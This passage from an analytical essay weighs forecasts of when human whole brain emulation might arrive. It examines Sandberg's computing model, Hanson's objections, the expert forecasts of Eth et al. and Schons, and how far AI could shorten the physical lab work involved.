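A possible confusion of units may make the model's dates too late. Sandberg says an emulation is unlikely ever to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which he describes as roughly the level of proteins. The roadmap puts the protein levels at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP/s. If Sandberg only mislabelled the unit, the dates are unaffected. But if the program also compared FLOP/s with MIPS, it made every requirement a million times too high, and computing power would have to double about twenty extra times to reach it.

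The model almost certainly understates the difficulty of scanning. It limits what a project can spend on computing but not on scanning, and assumes that scanning will take about as long as the Human Genome Project. That is probably why scanning is the last obstacle in only 8% of scenarios. If the first human connectome cost $100 billion, a project with $1 billion would have to wait for the cost to fall a hundredfold. The model also assumes that computers will have enough memory long before they are fast enough, but memory and communication already limit large simulations.

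Sandberg expected large-scale scanning research to begin within a thirty-year window, and twelve of those years have passed. The schedule is about on track if BRAIN CONNECTS, the American connectome programme launched in 2023, counts as the start. Otherwise, those twelve years are ruled out as starting dates and the forecast should move later.

How much warning people get also depends on which obstacle is solved last. If it is hardware, researchers will have emulated smaller animals years earlier, and $1 million will buy at most one human emulation at first. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could come suddenly, when computing is already cheap. In a quarter of the scenarios limited by scanning or neuroscience, $1 million would run several billion emulations from the start. Sandberg doubts that such extreme cases deserve much weight.

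### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson praised an earlier version of the model, which used the Nordhaus data, but objected to the S-shaped curve. In many scenarios, the price of computing stops falling for good by about 2040. Emulation then never becomes possible, and growing brains in the womb remains the cheapest way to produce a human mind. Hanson accepts that physical limits exist and that progress may slow. But he finds it very implausible that prices will reach a permanent floor so soon, especially while computers are far less efficient than brains and evolution hasn't perfected brains either.

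He also objected to the fixed range of budgets, because capping spending at $1 billion forever amounts to assuming that the economy stops growing too.

In his appendix on the pure exponential, Sandberg concedes that physical limits don't necessarily set a minimum price for computing, because a sufficiently rich civilisation could afford vast resources. Without a minimum price, computing eventually becomes cheap enough in every scenario. But the median date moves from 2064 to 2115, which seems odd, since removing an obstacle should make the date earlier.

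The delay occurs because the appendix removes the floor and also slows the growth. Its single exponential has to fit the whole history of computing, including the slow decades, so it misses the rapid growth around 2000, which the S-curve can follow before it levels off. A fairer test of Hanson's objection would remove only the floor and keep a faster growth rate. Sandberg didn't publish dates for that case, but he notes that with faster exponentials the hardware arrives sooner, and the date then depends on scanning and neuroscience.

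Hanson is right that a permanent floor on computing prices is a poor assumption. He is also right that $1 billion is not the most anyone will spend on a computer, since xAI's Colossus cost about $7 billion. But his objection is mostly about whether emulation will ever happen. A temporary slowdown would reduce the chance of emulation within thirty years nearly as much as a permanent floor would, and computing prices have fallen more slowly since 2015.

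### Forecasts from expert judgement

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, consider whether emulation is plausible by 2063. They identify four necessary technologies rather than extrapolating a single growth rate. These are scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and environment.

The two biggest uncertainties they found were whether researchers could develop tiny probes to record from living neurons, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They combined these into four scenarios and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation succeeds and people use it in moderately cooperative ways. The most likely of four scenarios can have a probability only slightly above 25%, so this may not be a strong prediction. Researchers have made little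 progress towards covering a whole brain with the probes.

Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast. He expects a convincing emulation of a fruit fly or larval fish between 2029 and 2034. If that works, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, the mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

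The late 2040s are well within thirty years of 2026, but adding even the smallest of Schons's delays pushes the date past 2056. Schons doesn't give probabilities for any of these dates, and bases them on conversations with experts and on guesses informed by trends, so we can't use them to estimate how likely success by 2056 is.

His forecast also requires the cost per neuron to fall about a hundredfold in the one to two decades he allows between the mouse and human emulations. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, but he allows only about ten times the money or somewhat more.

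In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute also called human emulation "likely a few decades away" and gave the same estimate of three to eight years for the fly and the fish. The article describes the report that Schons led, so it adds little independent support.

The first major test of Schons's forecast will come between 2029 and 2034, when the small-animal emulations are due. If they arrive on time, his later dates will be more credible. An earlier milestone, the zebrafish connectome due in 2026, was still unfinished in September and may be late.

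In a 2026 review, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues suggest that a brain model is better judged by how much biological measurement constrains it than by how many neurons it contains, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. By that standard, Moravec's and Kurzweil's projections of computing power would hardly count as forecasts of emulation. However, the reviewers are discussing continually updated models of living people, which are harder to make than a generic emulation.

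Neuroscientists' shorter-term forecasts have a mixed record too. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, reviews a 2014 essay collection, many of whose contributors were planning the large brain projects of the time. He concludes that research on new tools succeeded, sometimes by a different method from the one proposed, while turning discoveries into treatments remained hard. He also finds that people are very bad at predicting exponential technology. A forecaster may therefore be right that researchers will gain an ability but wrong about how and when.

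### Could AI compress the thirty years?

AI could bring these dates forward if it does much of the research. According to the 2026 LessWrong post that estimated the chips needed for an emulation, a human emulation would realistically still take more than twelve months if AI surpassed human researchers tomorrow. Six months might be enough with roughly $10 billion of equipment and no failures.

The estimate depends on steps that AI can't skip. Researchers would first have to work out how neurons change over time, partly by growing human neurons in dishes, where they take one to three months to mature. They would then test the whole method on a mouse, in rounds of at least two months, before scanning a human brain. The scan would divide the brain into 1.2 million cubes, each a millimetre wide. Swelling, staining and imaging one cube takes four to five days, but researchers can process thousands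 at once.

Some of these figures come from the post's largely AI-written appendices. The plan also depends on equipment that doesn't exist. Scanning a brain in a year would require about 16,000 fast light microscopes, of a kind that nobody has yet shown to work on fully expanded tissue. Factories make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. At 300 a year, making 16,000 would take more than fifty years, so the project would first have to build new factories.

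Schons thinks AI will greatly speed up some steps but doubts that the whole process will speed up as much, because it has dozens of steps that depend on one another and any of them can fail. Chemistry and physics determine how long tissue takes to process. Researchers also need years of hands-on training, expensive instruments and permission to use human tissue.

The disagreement comes down to how much of the work is physical and has to happen in sequence. If a project has P years of such work and W years of everything else, and AI makes everything else s times faster, then the total is

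T = P + W / s

Suppose a thirty-year project includes ten years of tissue work. If AI does the other twenty years of work ten times faster, the project takes twelve years. Infinitely fast AI would only reduce it to ten years.

The post's estimate requires P to be about a year. If each round of experiments takes two months, a year allows only six rounds in sequence. If researchers need sixty, the experiments alone take ten years. Better AI could reduce the number by choosing experiments well or running many at once, but it couldn't identify which molecules matter if nobody has measured them. Tests of long-term memory are also slow. Checking that an emulated mouse still learns normally after a year means keeping a living mouse for a year as a comparison.

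The evidence available in 2026 is thin but fits Schons's view better. Google's PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, yet Schons still expects a mouse connectome to take about five years. Wellcome's 2023 estimate was up to 17 years, so the projected total time has fallen by a factor of only a little over three, and Schons credits part of that reduction to expansion microscopy and protein barcodes.

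Google Research also belongs to the team mapping the zebrafish. That team started in 2019 and still hasn't finished. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) describes a project to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. Its planners know what current AI can do and still expect collecting the data to take that long.

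None of this measures how much AI speeds up work with tissue, and all of it involves AI that is far from able to replace human researchers. Mineault writes that neuroscientists at a major meeting in August 2026 were excited by AI-assisted tools and unsettled by how quickly AI was advancing in science. More capable AI could design better microscopes or make some of the recordings unnecessary. That would reduce P, which matters much more than speeding up the analysis further.

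AI could also delay emulation by weakening the reasons to pay for it. The LessWrong post estimates that 20,000 rented chips would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior office worker. If AI can do the same work more cheaply than either, nobody will build emulations for their labour. Schons became interested in emulation as a way to make AI safer, but says he is now less certain of that because AI is developing so quickly. He still sees a strong case for using emulations to study the brain and its diseases, but his plan would need tens of billions of dollars for that purpose.
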